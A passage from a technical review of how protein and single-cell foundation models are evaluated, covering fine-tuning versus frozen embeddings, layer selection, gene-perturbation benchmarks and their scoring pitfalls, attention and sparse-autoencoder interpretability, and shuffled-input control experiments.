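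On melting temperature, cell location and three of the mutation tasks, pretrained models beat the controls, but deeper layers and longer pretraining did not reliably help. For melting temperature, the rank correlation between layer depth and score was −0.43 in ESM-1b. Most of the improvement on these tasks came within the first three to five layers, so Li and colleagues conclude that the predictions rely on simple features that the network learns early. On the last two tasks in the table, pretraining gave no consistent gain over the controls.

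A common argument for large biological models is that they beat a one-hot encoding and an untrained network. That result shows that pretraining helped, but a much shorter pretraining run might have helped as much. The claim that a network has learned how proteins work is stronger if its score keeps rising as it gets better at its pretraining task. Model size alone is a poor guide, because on two of the tasks larger untrained networks also scored higher than smaller ones.

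The division between tasks that improve with pretraining and those that don't depends on a threshold that Li and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. They required a rank correlation of 0.9 to count a task as improving. Cell location reached 0.83 and melting temperature 0.55, but both count as not improving.

Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on the tasks with few labels. It raised ESM-1b's score by 0.13 with 381 labelled proteins and lowered it by 0.20 with 1,053. On that second dataset, tuning raised the largest CARP network's score from 0.43 to 0.73. Bikias, Stamkopoulos and Reddy (2025), in *PLMFit*, ran more than 2,900 experiments on seven protein engineering tasks. They concluded that the choice depends mainly on the amount and diversity of the data, and that tuning helps most when labels are limited and the model must generalise beyond them. Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature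 distortion predicts harm in some of those cases, so a laboratory with a few hundred labels should test both options.

### Which layer to read

Most users take features from the last layer of a frozen model, which pretraining shapes to predict hidden amino acids. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, 2026) tested whether this is the right choice by fitting small probes to every layer of 13 protein models on 15 tasks. The last layer was best in 39 of 186 cases with linear probes and in 30 with a nearest-neighbour probe.

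Those counts exaggerate the problem. ESM-2 with 650 million weights has 33 layers, so if all were equally good, the last would score best by chance only about 3% of the time. How scores change with depth is better evidence. On whole-protein tasks, scores rose steeply over the first few layers, peaked somewhere in the middle and fell in the deepest layers. On tasks about single amino acids, such as predicting secondary structure, they rose through almost the whole network. Joeres and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which also concerns single amino acids.

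They supported this explanation by fine-tuning the 150-million-weight ESM-2 on six tasks and probing it again. After tuning, the scores generally rose with every layer, and the network became worse at predicting hidden amino acids. Fine-tuning therefore moves task-relevant information to the end of the network, where the readout can use it. In a comparison between a frozen last layer and a tuned one, this move appears as a gain, even if an earlier frozen layer would have done nearly as well.

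Reading a better layer improved the results by up to 37%, although the gain was often marginal. These gains may be slightly overstated because the scores come from the same data used to compare the layers. Comparing layers on 15% of the labelled data consistently identified one with at least 95% of the best layer's performance. Dropping the layers after the chosen layer also makes the model faster.

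The layer result makes it less clear that early peaks are a sign of simple features, as Li and colleagues interpret them. A middle layer could hold fairly complex information that the last layers rearrange to predict amino acids. When each model's best layer was used, scores did improve with model size. For melting temperature, they rose from 0.61 for the smallest ESM-2 to 0.79 for the largest. Joeres and colleagues didn't repeat this with untrained networks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from pretraining.

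Language models show the same pattern. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. Chen and colleagues chose Geneformer's second-to-last layer for similar reasons, but nobody appears to have run a comparison this large on cell models.

### Tuned cell models and logistic regression

Fine-tuning was the standard way to use the first cell models, and their developers reported strong results for naming cell types. *A deep dive into single-cell RNA sequencing foundation models*, an early challenge, compared fine-tuned scBERT and scGPT with logistic regression on gene expression with an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero. The simple classifier performed about as well as both. The paper also showed that fine-tuning results can depend on the training settings and the random starting values.

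Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Fundamental Limitations of Foundation Models in Single-Cell Transcriptomics* reports that trained versions of scGPT, Geneformer and a third model all scored below Seurat, a standard statistical toolkit, on two datasets of 13,000 and 15,000 cells. Geneformer, the best of the three, trailed Seurat by 9% in accuracy. All three had the same training settings, which may not have suited every model.

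In *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, most of the 13 cell models reached about 98% accuracy after tuning, as did a classifier on principal components, which ranked second overall. The methods also tended to misclassify the same cells, which suggests that the remaining errors come from ambiguous cell types or labels. This test could hardly reveal an advantage for any model. It may also be easier than labelling cells from a new patient, because every cell type appears in both the training and test data and the description mentions no donor holdout.

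In this research, "fine-tuned" can refer to very different amounts of training. The survey *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* notes that scGPT's developers train all its weights to label cell types, while scFoundation's developers train a single layer of the encoder. The survey's own benchmark unfreezes two layers of scFoundation but keeps SCimilarity frozen and trains only a new classifier on its embeddings.

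### Unfamiliar diseases, species and laboratory methods

The case for tuning cell models is stronger when the target data differ from the pretraining data. He et al. tested scBERT, Geneformer and scGPT on T cells from lung tumours and on cells from patients with multiple sclerosis or COVID-19. They compared frozen models, full fine-tuning and four kinds of small adaptor, including LoRA. On the lung tumour data, the adaptors were 4.3% to 9.2% more accurate than full fine-tuning and 39.7% to 72.6% more accurate than the frozen models.

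They also applied scGPT, which was trained only on human cells, to other animals. For the worm *C. elegans*, the adaptors reached about 80% accuracy. The reported improvements of 145% over the frozen model and 15.3% over full fine-tuning imply accuracies of about 33% and 69% for those two methods.

The gap between frozen and adapted models is hard to interpret because He and colleagues classified cells from the frozen models by a vote among the ten nearest labelled cells, but gave the adapted models a trained classifier. A linear classifier on the frozen embeddings might have closed much of the gap. The comparison between adaptors and full fine-tuning is fairer because both have a trained classifier, although He and colleagues designed the adaptor method themselves. They compared it only with general tools such as Seurat, not with logistic regression on expression.

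He et al. adapted scGPT to mouse brain cells using full fine-tuning and adaptors, then applied the resulting models without further training to two independent datasets. Full fine-tuning stayed accurate on the dataset from the same sequencing method but lost accuracy on the one from a different method, while the adaptors did well on both. When they removed donors from the labelled data, full fine-tuning also lost more accuracy than the adaptors did. Both results fit the theory that changing many weights on limited data damages features the model needs elsewhere.

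Training only adaptors sometimes works less well than also training the original weights. *CellxPert* (2026) reports this for another cell model, so its developers trained both the LoRA matrices and the original weights. They used rank 256, at which the correction to a 512 by 512 matrix would have as many parameters as the matrix itself. Because the original weights were also trained, this is full fine-tuning with extra parameters.

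### What a gain from fine-tuning implies

Fine-tuning can raise a score even when the frozen model already contained the structure. In predicting a protein's location in the cell, a learned average over frozen vectors recovered most of the gain from fine-tuning. On whole-protein tasks, an earlier layer often holds more usable information than the last. Researchers should try both readouts before concluding that the frozen model lacks the information.

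A fine-tuned model can also learn a task from its labels with little help from pretraining. Schmirler and colleagues found signs of this on the mutant datasets, where performance depended mainly on the architecture and less on what the network had learned in pretraining. Training the same architecture from random weights would measure this directly. If it reached the same score, the fine-tuned model's score would be weak evidence about the structure in the pretrained model.

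The case that a frozen network lacks some biological structure is stronger for proteins that are rare in its pretraining data. *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes* reports that fine-tuning on viral proteins separated viral protein families more clearly and produced more accurate sequence alignments. But the frozen network may still have encoded the families in a form that distances between its embeddings don't reveal. If several kinds of readout fail on every layer, the information is more likely to be missing, though a more flexible readout could still find it.

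The lack of a gain from fine-tuning is just as ambiguous. Fine-tuning barely improved secondary structure prediction in protein models, and Li and colleagues provide independent evidence that pretraining had already encoded that structure. But when tuned cell models and principal components both score 98%, it is more likely that the task is too easy to measure what either contains.

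## Tests against gene-perturbation experiments

On many cell-type tasks, simple methods and large models score almost the same. Perturbation experiments are a harder test because they measure causal effects. Biologists use CRISPR, a gene-targeting tool, to turn a chosen gene down (CRISPRi) or up (CRISPRa) in many cells. They then sequence the cells' RNA to see how the activity of other genes changed. A model's usual task is to predict these changes for a gene whose perturbation was not in its training data.

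Pretraining mostly shows a model which genes are active together in undisturbed cells, which doesn't determine what happens when an experiment changes one of them. Suppose a hidden factor with variance 1 drives genes A and B equally, and each gene adds its own noise with variance 0.25. The correlation between A and B is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. Now suppose instead that A drives B directly, with $B = 0.8A + \text{noise}$, where A has variance 1.25 and the noise has variance 0.45. If all the variables are normally distributed around zero, both arrangements produce the same distribution of measurements. But lowering A by one unit does nothing to B if a hidden factor drives both, and lowers B by 0.8 units if A drives B.

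Real pretraining data cover many tissues and often include the driving genes, so they could rule out some arrangements. But the training task does little to make a model rule them out. *Genes Are Not Words*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that models can fill in a hidden gene from a few closely correlated partners.

### Pairs of genes and the additive baseline

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) with two other neural networks and some simple rules. One of the other networks, GEARS, uses the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, to relate an unseen gene to genes in its training data.

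Their test of gene pairs used the Norman dataset, in which biologists raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The training data contained all the single genes and half the pairs, and the other 62 pairs served as the test. The additive baseline predicts the expression after perturbing A and B together as

$$\hat{y} = y^{A} + y^{B} - y^{\varnothing},$$

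where $y^{A}$ and $y^{B}$ are the measured averages for the single perturbations and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the average for control cells. If perturbing A raises a gene by 1 unit and perturbing B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, although the same single-gene measurements were in their training data.

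The additive rule can't predict interactions, in which the effect of perturbing two genes together differs from the sum of their single effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene, and no network identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. This baseline is more reasonable than it sounds, because its prediction differs most from the additive one where the single effects are large, and most of the interactions they classified were "buffering", meaning that the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The networks rarely predicted the opposite case, in which two perturbations reinforce each other, and correct predictions of it were even rarer.

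### Gene embeddings in a linear model

For single genes that are absent from the training data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two K562 datasets and one from RPE1, a line of cells from the retina. They designed a linear model in which the pretrained part is easy to replace:

$$Y_{\text{train}} \approx G\,W P^{\top} + b .$$

$Y_{\text{train}}$ has one row for each measured gene and one column for each training perturbation. $G$ describes each measured gene with $K$ numbers, $P$ describes each perturbation with $L$ numbers, and $b$ is each gene's average over the training perturbations. Fitting finds only the small matrix $W$, which has a closed formula:

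$$W = (G^{\top}G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,G^{\top}(Y_{\text{train}} - b)\,P\,(P^{\top}P + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1 .$$

In the plain version, $G$ holds the first ten principal components of the training data, and $P$ consists of the rows of $G$ for the perturbed genes, so $W$ has 100 entries. To predict an unseen perturbation, the model looks up the target gene's row $p$ and computes $GWp^{\top} + b$. If the rows contain nothing useful about the effects of perturbing a gene, the best $W$ is close to zero, and every prediction is close to the average $b$.

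None of the deep networks tested on this task consistently beat the linear model or even the average. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then replaced $G$ with gene embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation, taking scFoundation's directly from its stored weights. They also tried a matrix $P$ derived from GEARS's Gene Ontology annotations. With these embeddings, the linear model matched or outperformed scGPT and GEARS with their own prediction layers. It also beat the average with embeddings from scGPT or scFoundation.

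The pretrained vectors therefore contain decodable information about perturbations, and the full networks scored poorly partly because of how they turn those vectors into predictions. But neither set of pretrained embeddings consistently beat the plain linear model, so ten principal components of the training data provided about as much information. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues conclude that pretraining on cell atlases gave only a small benefit over random embeddings.

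The only approach that consistently beat the others took $P$ from perturbation data in another cell line, for example using K562 results to predict RPE1. This task is easier than it looks because the K562 data often include the effect of perturbing the same gene, which the model can carry over to RPE1. Consistent with this, its predictions were more accurate for genes that behave similarly in the two lines.

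Three of the four datasets came from K562, a cancer cell line, and Geneformer's developers excluded such lines from its pretraining data, so the benchmark may understate how well the models can perform in healthy tissue. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also kept perturbations that may have failed to change their target gene.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, tested the contribution of pretraining more directly. They fine-tuned scGPT ten times on each of three datasets, each time from both pretrained and random weights. The average correlation between predicted and true changes in expression differed by only 0.004 between the two versions, but the pretrained version scored 0.10 lower than simply predicting the average of the training perturbations. Because both versions did worse than that average,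 their similar scores are weak evidence about the pretrained weights, though they do show that the weights were not a useful starting point for this kind of training.

### Frozen cell embeddings in PertEval-scFM

Wenteler, Occhetta and colleagues (2025), in *PertEval-scFM*, tested frozen embeddings of cells instead of genes. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026), which follows the same protocol, describes the features as averages of a model's embeddings over a sample of control cells. For scFoundation, the procedure sets the target gene's count to zero before the cell enters the network. A small predictor then learns to predict changes in expression from the features. Wenteler and colleagues call this setting "zero-shot", although only the foundation model stays frozen and the predictor trains on perturbation data.

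Wenteler and colleagues found that the embeddings gave limited improvement over simple baselines, particularly when the test perturbations differed from the training ones. They also reported, in an earlier workshop version of *PertEval-scFM*, that every model struggled with strong or unusual effects.

The choice of features may explain part of this result. Setting one gene's count to zero among a thousand or more might barely change a vector that summarises the whole cell, so the predictor would have little information for distinguishing perturbations. The gene embeddings in the linear model avoid this problem because each perturbation has its own vector.

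### Scores that reward predicting the average

Such simple baselines may also do well because of how researchers score predictions. A perturbation changes few genes by much, so the expression profiles before and after are nearly the same, and almost any model's predictions have a correlation close to 1 with the full profile. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), all the models had high correlations with the full profile on a genome-scale dataset, but much lower correlations with the change from control.

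Correlating the changes is also flawed, because a model can score well by predicting only the shift that many perturbations share. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found that perturbed cells often differ from control cells in the same way whichever gene the experiment targeted. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells but only 25% of control cells were in G1, the stage before a cell copies its DNA, probably because many perturbations damage the chromosomes and RPE1 cells respond by pausing their division.

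In a simple example with four genes, every perturbation changes the genes by 3, −3, 0 and 0 on average, and the perturbation being tested adds its own effect of 0, 0, 1 and −1.

| Prediction | Changes from control | Correlation, measured from control | Correlation, measured from the perturbed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shift only | 3, −3, 0, 0 | 0.95 | None (no variation to correlate) |
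| Specific effect backwards | 3, −3, −1, 1 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Correct | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |

Viñas Torné and colleagues measured the size of the shared shift in ten datasets. This size correlated at 0.91 with the scores of fine-tuned scGPT and at 0.95 with those of GEARS, meaning that much of the apparent skill depended on the dataset. When they measured changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from control, every method scored low on unseen single-gene perturbations, with scGPT marginally ahead. In a separate test on K562 cells, they used the predictions to distinguish perturbations that cause chromosome damage from those that don't. Only fine-tuned scGPT did substantially better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.73. Its predictions were best for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins, including the genes for ribosomes.

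*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) showed that common scores reward models that make nearly the same prediction for every perturbation. A follow-up, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 13 scores could separate a good prediction from an uninformative one on 14 datasets. The good prediction essentially comes from resampling cells that received the same perturbation, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. Mean squared error and the correlation of changes from control often failed the test. Scores that weight each gene by the size of its true response passed, and on those scores the deep models beat the average, the control and the linear baselines.

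Weighting can have a large effect. Suppose 20 of 5,000 genes respond by 1 unit and measurement noise adds a squared error of 0.01 to every gene. A perfect prediction has a total squared error of 50, which is less than a third below the 70 for a prediction of no change. For the 20 responding genes alone, the totals are 0.2 and 20.2.

In a later talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) pointed out that a score restricted to the most changed genes contains no negative examples, so it can't penalize a model for predicting changes that don't happen. They also objected that it is unclear what a good baseline would be when changes are measured from the perturbed average.

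Contests have had the same problem. LaPierre notes in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that one leading entry in the 2025 contest was named "Leaderboard Hacker". His own simple regression on averaged cells placed 38th among more than 1,200 entries.

Better scores weaken the claim that deep models learn nothing about perturbations. They don't establish what information a frozen model contains, because the models in these comparisons were trained on perturbation data, and outperforming an average is weak evidence for a claim about pretraining.

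### Where pretrained features help

Two large benchmarks from 2026 tested frozen gene embeddings with simple readouts. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) used six CRISPRi datasets with 86 to 2,393 perturbations each, and always tested on perturbations left out of training. The table gives the scores on the 50 to 200 genes that changed most.

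| Method | Squared error (lower is better) | Correlation of changes | Overlap with the truly most changed genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on Gene Ontology features | 0.127 | 0.55 | 7.2% |
| Random forest on frozen scFoundation embeddings | 0.118 | 0.52 | 7.1% |
| Average of the training perturbations | 0.124 | 0.49 | 6.7% |
| Ridge regression on frozen scFoundation embeddings | 0.123 | 0.46 | 6.4% |
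| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.45 | 6.3% |

The frozen embeddings beat the average on all three scores only with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, they were barely ahead on squared error and behind on the other two scores, so testing only a linear readout would have missed most of the gain. The gain is modest, and every method found only about one in 14 of the most changed genes. The correlation still measures changes from control, which favours the average.

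Panagopoulos and colleagues also found an error in a common way of counting the genes that a model predicts will change. Many models predict one profile per perturbation, and the scoring software copies it to match the number of measured cells, then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic grows by a factor of about 7.6 although the prediction hasn't changed. As a result, a baseline that predicts only the average control cell was scored as predicting significant changes in 69.2% of the cases.

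The most favourable evidence comes from *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, in which Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models. On the small Norman dataset, they saw no clear benefit from foundation models, as in earlier benchmarks. On four cell lines with about 2,000 perturbations each, differences between embeddings were consistent. Their main readout was a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the effect of perturbing a gene by averaging the measured effects of perturbing the genes closest to it in the embedding.

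Frozen embeddings from scGPT and AIDO.Cell clearly beat principal components of the control cells. AIDO.Cell comes from GenBio AI, where Cole works. Geneformer and TranscriptFormer typically ranked below the average of the training perturbations. The ten best sources of embeddings all drew on prior knowledge, such as databases of protein interactions or written descriptions of genes. In K562 cells, the best one closed 77% of the gap between the training average and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

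That success comes partly from the biologists' past experiments recorded in those databases. Likewise, in *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026), the gene embeddings that helped GEARS most, ahead of those from scGPT and scFoundation, came from a cell model with such knowledge added during pretraining.

Cole and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their better models. One fine-tuning method improved on AIDO.Cell's frozen embeddings, but another did worse than them, and fine-tuning a model of the protein network also reduced its performance. They attribute the losses to the small size of perturbation datasets. When the task was to predict the effect of a known perturbation in a new cell line, replacing the embedding with an arbitrary label for each perturbation made little difference to most scores, so pretraining contributed little on that task.

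A frozen model can help with these predictions without encoding what causes what, because the nearest-neighbour rule requires only that the model place genes with similar roles close together. For example, ribosome genes vary together in undisturbed cells, and turning down any of them disrupts protein production in much the same way. A model that has learned which genes vary together can therefore predict the effect of turning down one from the measured effects of turning down the others.

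### Attention as a map of regulation

Some researchers infer gene regulation from a cell model's attention, assuming that a gene attends to the genes that control it. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this against CRISPRi data in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. For each gene perturbed in K562 cells, he ranked the other genes by their attention score with it in Geneformer and measured how well the ranking identified the genes whose expression changed. He chose layer 13 in advance, using separate brain-tissue data.

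| Score used to rank the genes | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 13 | 0.704 | |
| Attention, layer 15 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the candidate gene alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |

Attention at layer 13 did no better than an ordinary correlation computed from one dataset. Both did worse than the variance of the candidate gene, which ranks candidates the same way whichever gene the experiment perturbed. A gene that varies a lot in unperturbed cells tends to change after many different perturbations, so a method can get a good AUROC on this test without information about gene regulation.

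Kendiukhov then tested whether attention improves prediction beyond such properties. He fitted a logistic regression to 559,720 pairs of perturbed gene and candidate gene. Using only the candidate's average expression, its variance and how often its count was zero, the model reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered the AUROC by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. The result held with a non-linear model and when the model was tested on candidate genes left out of training. This is the strongest part of the study, because the sample is large enough to detect even a small gain.

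Kendiukhov's test of causes inside the model is much weaker. He ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each recovered a curated list of regulatory links, then switched off the best ones. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 left the AUROC between 0.701 and 0.704, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But the baseline AUROC of 0.704 suggests that he read the scores from the attention in layer 13, and nothing after that point in the network can change them. This would explain why switching off every head in layer 14 gave exactly the baseline score. The signal from the curated list is concentrated in late layers, so many of the "regulatory" heads probably came too late to affect the score, whereas a random set would include early ones. A fair test would compare heads from the same layers.

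The RPE1 results also complicate Kendiukhov's reading that attention reflects co-expression. Attention beat correlation there by 0.09 across 1,251 perturbations, and by more when he restricted the test to the 2,000 most variable genes. In a CRISPRa dataset from K562 cells the order reversed, with 0.55 for attention and 0.65 for correlation. Because attention sometimes beats the correlations in the test data, it can't simply be a copy of them. It may reflect properties of individual genes. When he removed the influence of expression level and similar properties from the K562 scores, attention lost about 76% of its above-chance agreement with the curated list, while correlation lost only 9%. Variance also beat attention in RPE1. In the title of the *BMC Genomics* version, he claims only that attention adds no incremental value over gene-level features, and the evidence supports this better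 than the original title.

A model trained on interventions may behave differently. In *Central Dogma Transformer II*, Ota (2026) trained a network on DNA embeddings and CRISPRi data from K562 cells. Its internal maps recovered known targets of the regulator *GFI1B* 6.6 times as often as expected by chance. This is early evidence, because the test set contained only five held-out genes. The regulatory signal may have come from the perturbation data rather than from pretraining on undisturbed cells.

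### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

Attention is only one part of the network, and regulatory knowledge could sit in the vectors that pass between layers. These are hard to read directly, because a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For a gene's vector $x$ at some layer, it computes

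$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Each entry of $f$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction.

Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of Geneformer and scGPT, with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions and $k = 32$. For Geneformer, each autoencoder thus represents a vector of 1,152 numbers using 32 of 4,608 features. The reconstructions explained about 82% of the variance in Geneformer and 90% in scGPT. Across all layers, 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT were active at least occasionally.

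To label a feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped with known gene sets in five databases more than chance would predict. This labelled 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's, although a comparison with random directions would show how much of this comes from training. The labels in Geneformer's earliest layers include textbook processes such as DNA replication and cell division, while those in layer 11 tend towards broader programmes such as cell differentiation. Deleting single features showed that Geneformer uses some of this structure.

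Kendiukhov adds that 99.8% of Geneformer's features match none of the 50 main axes from a singular value decomposition, but geometry alone guarantees a figure of roughly 98%. An axis can have a cosine above 0.7 with at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and the features are nearly perpendicular to one another. Fifty axes could therefore match only about 100 of a layer's 4,608 features.

Kendiukhov tested regulation with CRISPRi data on 48 transcription factors. If the model had learned which genes a factor controls, reducing that factor's expression should change the features tied to those genes more than other features. This happened for only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%). In case the K562 cells were too uniform, he then trained the autoencoders on cells from several tissues, and the number rose to 5. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, two or three successes would be expected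 by chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that the models' representations are the bottleneck. But the small sample is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%. Lists of a factor's targets are also incomplete and often come from other cell types, and some knockdowns may not have worked. A better check would run the same test on factors whose targets clearly responded in the K562 experiment itself.

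Frozen cell models seem to hold information about which genes vary together and which belong to the same pathway, and this helps to predict perturbations when genes in a pathway have similar effects. Nobody has yet shown that they hold information about which gene controls which. A direct test would use pairs of genes, matched for expression and variance, in which turning down the first changes the second but not the reverse. Correlation is the same in both directions, so a frozen model that identified the regulator better than chance would have learned something that correlation can't provide.

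## Control experiments: shuffled inputs, untrained networks and swapped states

A frozen model can score well on a biological task for reasons unrelated to what it learned in pretraining. Researchers can check for this by scrambling the model's input, replacing its weights with random numbers, or swapping its internal vectors between cells. In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li used all three checks. They tested four pretrained cell models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer and the Arc Institute's State) and small six-layer transformers they trained on about 200,000 cells from ten tissue studies. These "controlled" networks learned a task like scGPT's and were small enough for the researchers to change one factor at a time.

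### Four versions of every cell

Zhang, Yang and Li gave each pretrained model four versions of every cell:

- the original cell
- a clamped cell, in which every detected gene has the same value, so only the list of detected genes is left
- a cell with its values shuffled among the detected genes
- a cell with permuted gene identities, which keeps the number of genes and their values but attaches the values to the wrong genes

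They then fitted a new classifier to the frozen embeddings of each version and tested it on other donors. Their measure of what survives is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{G(\text{altered}) - G(\text{permuted})}{G(\text{original}) - G(\text{permuted})},$$

where $G$ is the gain over always predicting the average. Retention is 100% if the alteration costs nothing and 0% if it does as much damage as permuting the genes. For example, with all labels scGPT had a macro-F1 of 83.3 points on the original cells and about 81.6 on the clamped ones. The published retention implies a score of about 9.4 for permuted genes, which gives $72.2/73.9 \approx 98\%$.

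The table shows how much of the gain each model kept on clamped cells. Geneformer receives no values, so clamping it means putting the detected genes in random order.

| Model | Cell types, two labelled cells per type | Cell types, all labels | Surface proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT | 101.0% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| scFoundation | 100.3% | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| Geneformer | 107.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
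| State | 89.4% | | 94.3% |

State is the exception on cell types, probably because it encodes the size of each count more directly. Results for individual donors also varied widely around the averages. For scGPT, clamping changed individual donors' scores by −16.8 to +8.4 points.

scGPT does respond to the values. Shuffling them cost it almost 5 points, more than removing them, because wrong values are worse than none. But a classifier fitted to the clamped embeddings can do nearly as well without them. The measurements help explain this. In the tissue studies with raw counts, about two thirds of the nonzero entries were single molecules, and whether a gene was detected accounted for 83% of the variance in its expression. scGPT also breaks ties at random when it sorts values into bins, so a gene with one molecule can land in almost any bin. When Zhang, Yang and Li replaced the bins in a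 controlled network with a rank that treats ties equally and a relative magnitude, macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.77. Some of the models' indifference to expression levels may therefore come from how they encode them.

A frozen model can thus separate cell types well using little more than a yes-or-no list already in the measurement. A fair baseline is a simple method applied to the same list. scGPT beat principal components of that list, so pretraining contributed something to how it arranges cells. Expression levels matter more for finding proteins that work in the same complex, where clamping kept 88% of the gain in scGPT and 83% in scFoundation.

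The result also holds for chromatin accessibility, a measure of which stretches of DNA are open in a cell. EpiAgent, a model trained on such data, had a macro-F1 of 0.462 on the original cells, 0.455 when the values were reduced to yes or no, and 0.109 when the DNA positions were permuted. This test is stricter because it used the same classifier throughout.

Shuffling can also expose reliance on surface features of the input. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) tested Ember-V1, a text model that received each cell as a list of gene names ordered by expression. Scrambling the gene names lowered performance only moderately, and scrambling the order as well did not eliminate it. The paper concludes that the model uses both knowledge of marker genes and simple similarity between lists.

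In other cases, shuffling supports a claim of extraction. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026) connected Evo 2 to four frozen language models without training anything and asked 7,208 questions about genes. Accuracy was 16.7 to 26.1 percentage points higher with real DNA than with shuffled DNA. Neither shuffled DNA nor a random map between the two models did better than a sham input. With a trained adaptor, the difference between real and shuffled DNA was only 0.8 points, which showed that the adaptor had barely learned to use the DNA.

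### Sequencing depth in masked prediction

Cell typing is not the task these models were trained for, so Zhang, Yang and Li also examined how a network fills in hidden expression values. They imitated its predictions with a short formula. For gene $g$ in cell $c$,

$$\hat{y}_{cg} = \mu_g + b_g + \sum_{k=1}^{3} v_{gk}\,u_{ck}.$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the gene's average in the study and $b_g$ is a fixed offset. The three numbers $u_{ck}$ describe the whole cell, and $v_{gk}$ sets how strongly the gene responds to each. A linear map computes the three numbers from the visible genes, their bins and four summary statistics.

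The researchers fitted the formula to the network's outputs instead of the true expression values, because two methods can get similar scores while computing different things. For example, a nearest-neighbour method achieved 81% of the network's gain but reproduced only 22% of its predictions. The table shows the share of the network's predictions, beyond study averages, that the formula reproduced on held-out donors.

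| Formula | Controlled network | Pretrained scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gene offsets alone | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Offsets and three numbers per cell | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Two independently trained controlled networks agree at only 0.84, so the formula comes close to that limit. The most important of the three numbers tracks sequencing depth, measured by how many genes the experiment detected in the cell. Depth alone accounts for 68% of what the three numbers add to the offsets, and depth and broad cell type together account for 85%. In scGPT the two together account for a similar share, but cell type contributes more than depth.

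Much of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a cell has 2,000 detected genes, 66% of them with one molecule. Random tie-breaking spreads those genes over the lowest 33 of 50 bins, so their average bin is 17. In a shallower sample of the same cell, with 1,000 detected genes and 82% of them at one molecule, the average bin is 21. A network that estimates depth can predict this rise without having learned any biology.

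Zhang, Yang and Li tested the formula on a change it had not been fitted to by randomly discarding half or three quarters of the visible molecules in each cell. The formula predicted the resulting changes in the controlled network's answers with an $R^2$ of 0.78 and 0.81, and in scGPT's answers with an $R^2$ of 0.47 and 0.56.

The formula describes pretrained models less completely than the controlled networks. On the same five studies, the three numbers captured 47% of what the offsets left unexplained in scGPT and 76% in the controlled network. The fit also worsens with longer training. Three passes over a million cells raised the network's gain by 70%, after which the formula reached only 0.70 with three numbers and needed eight to reach 0.79. A network trained on 33 million cells may well compute things that a small one does not.

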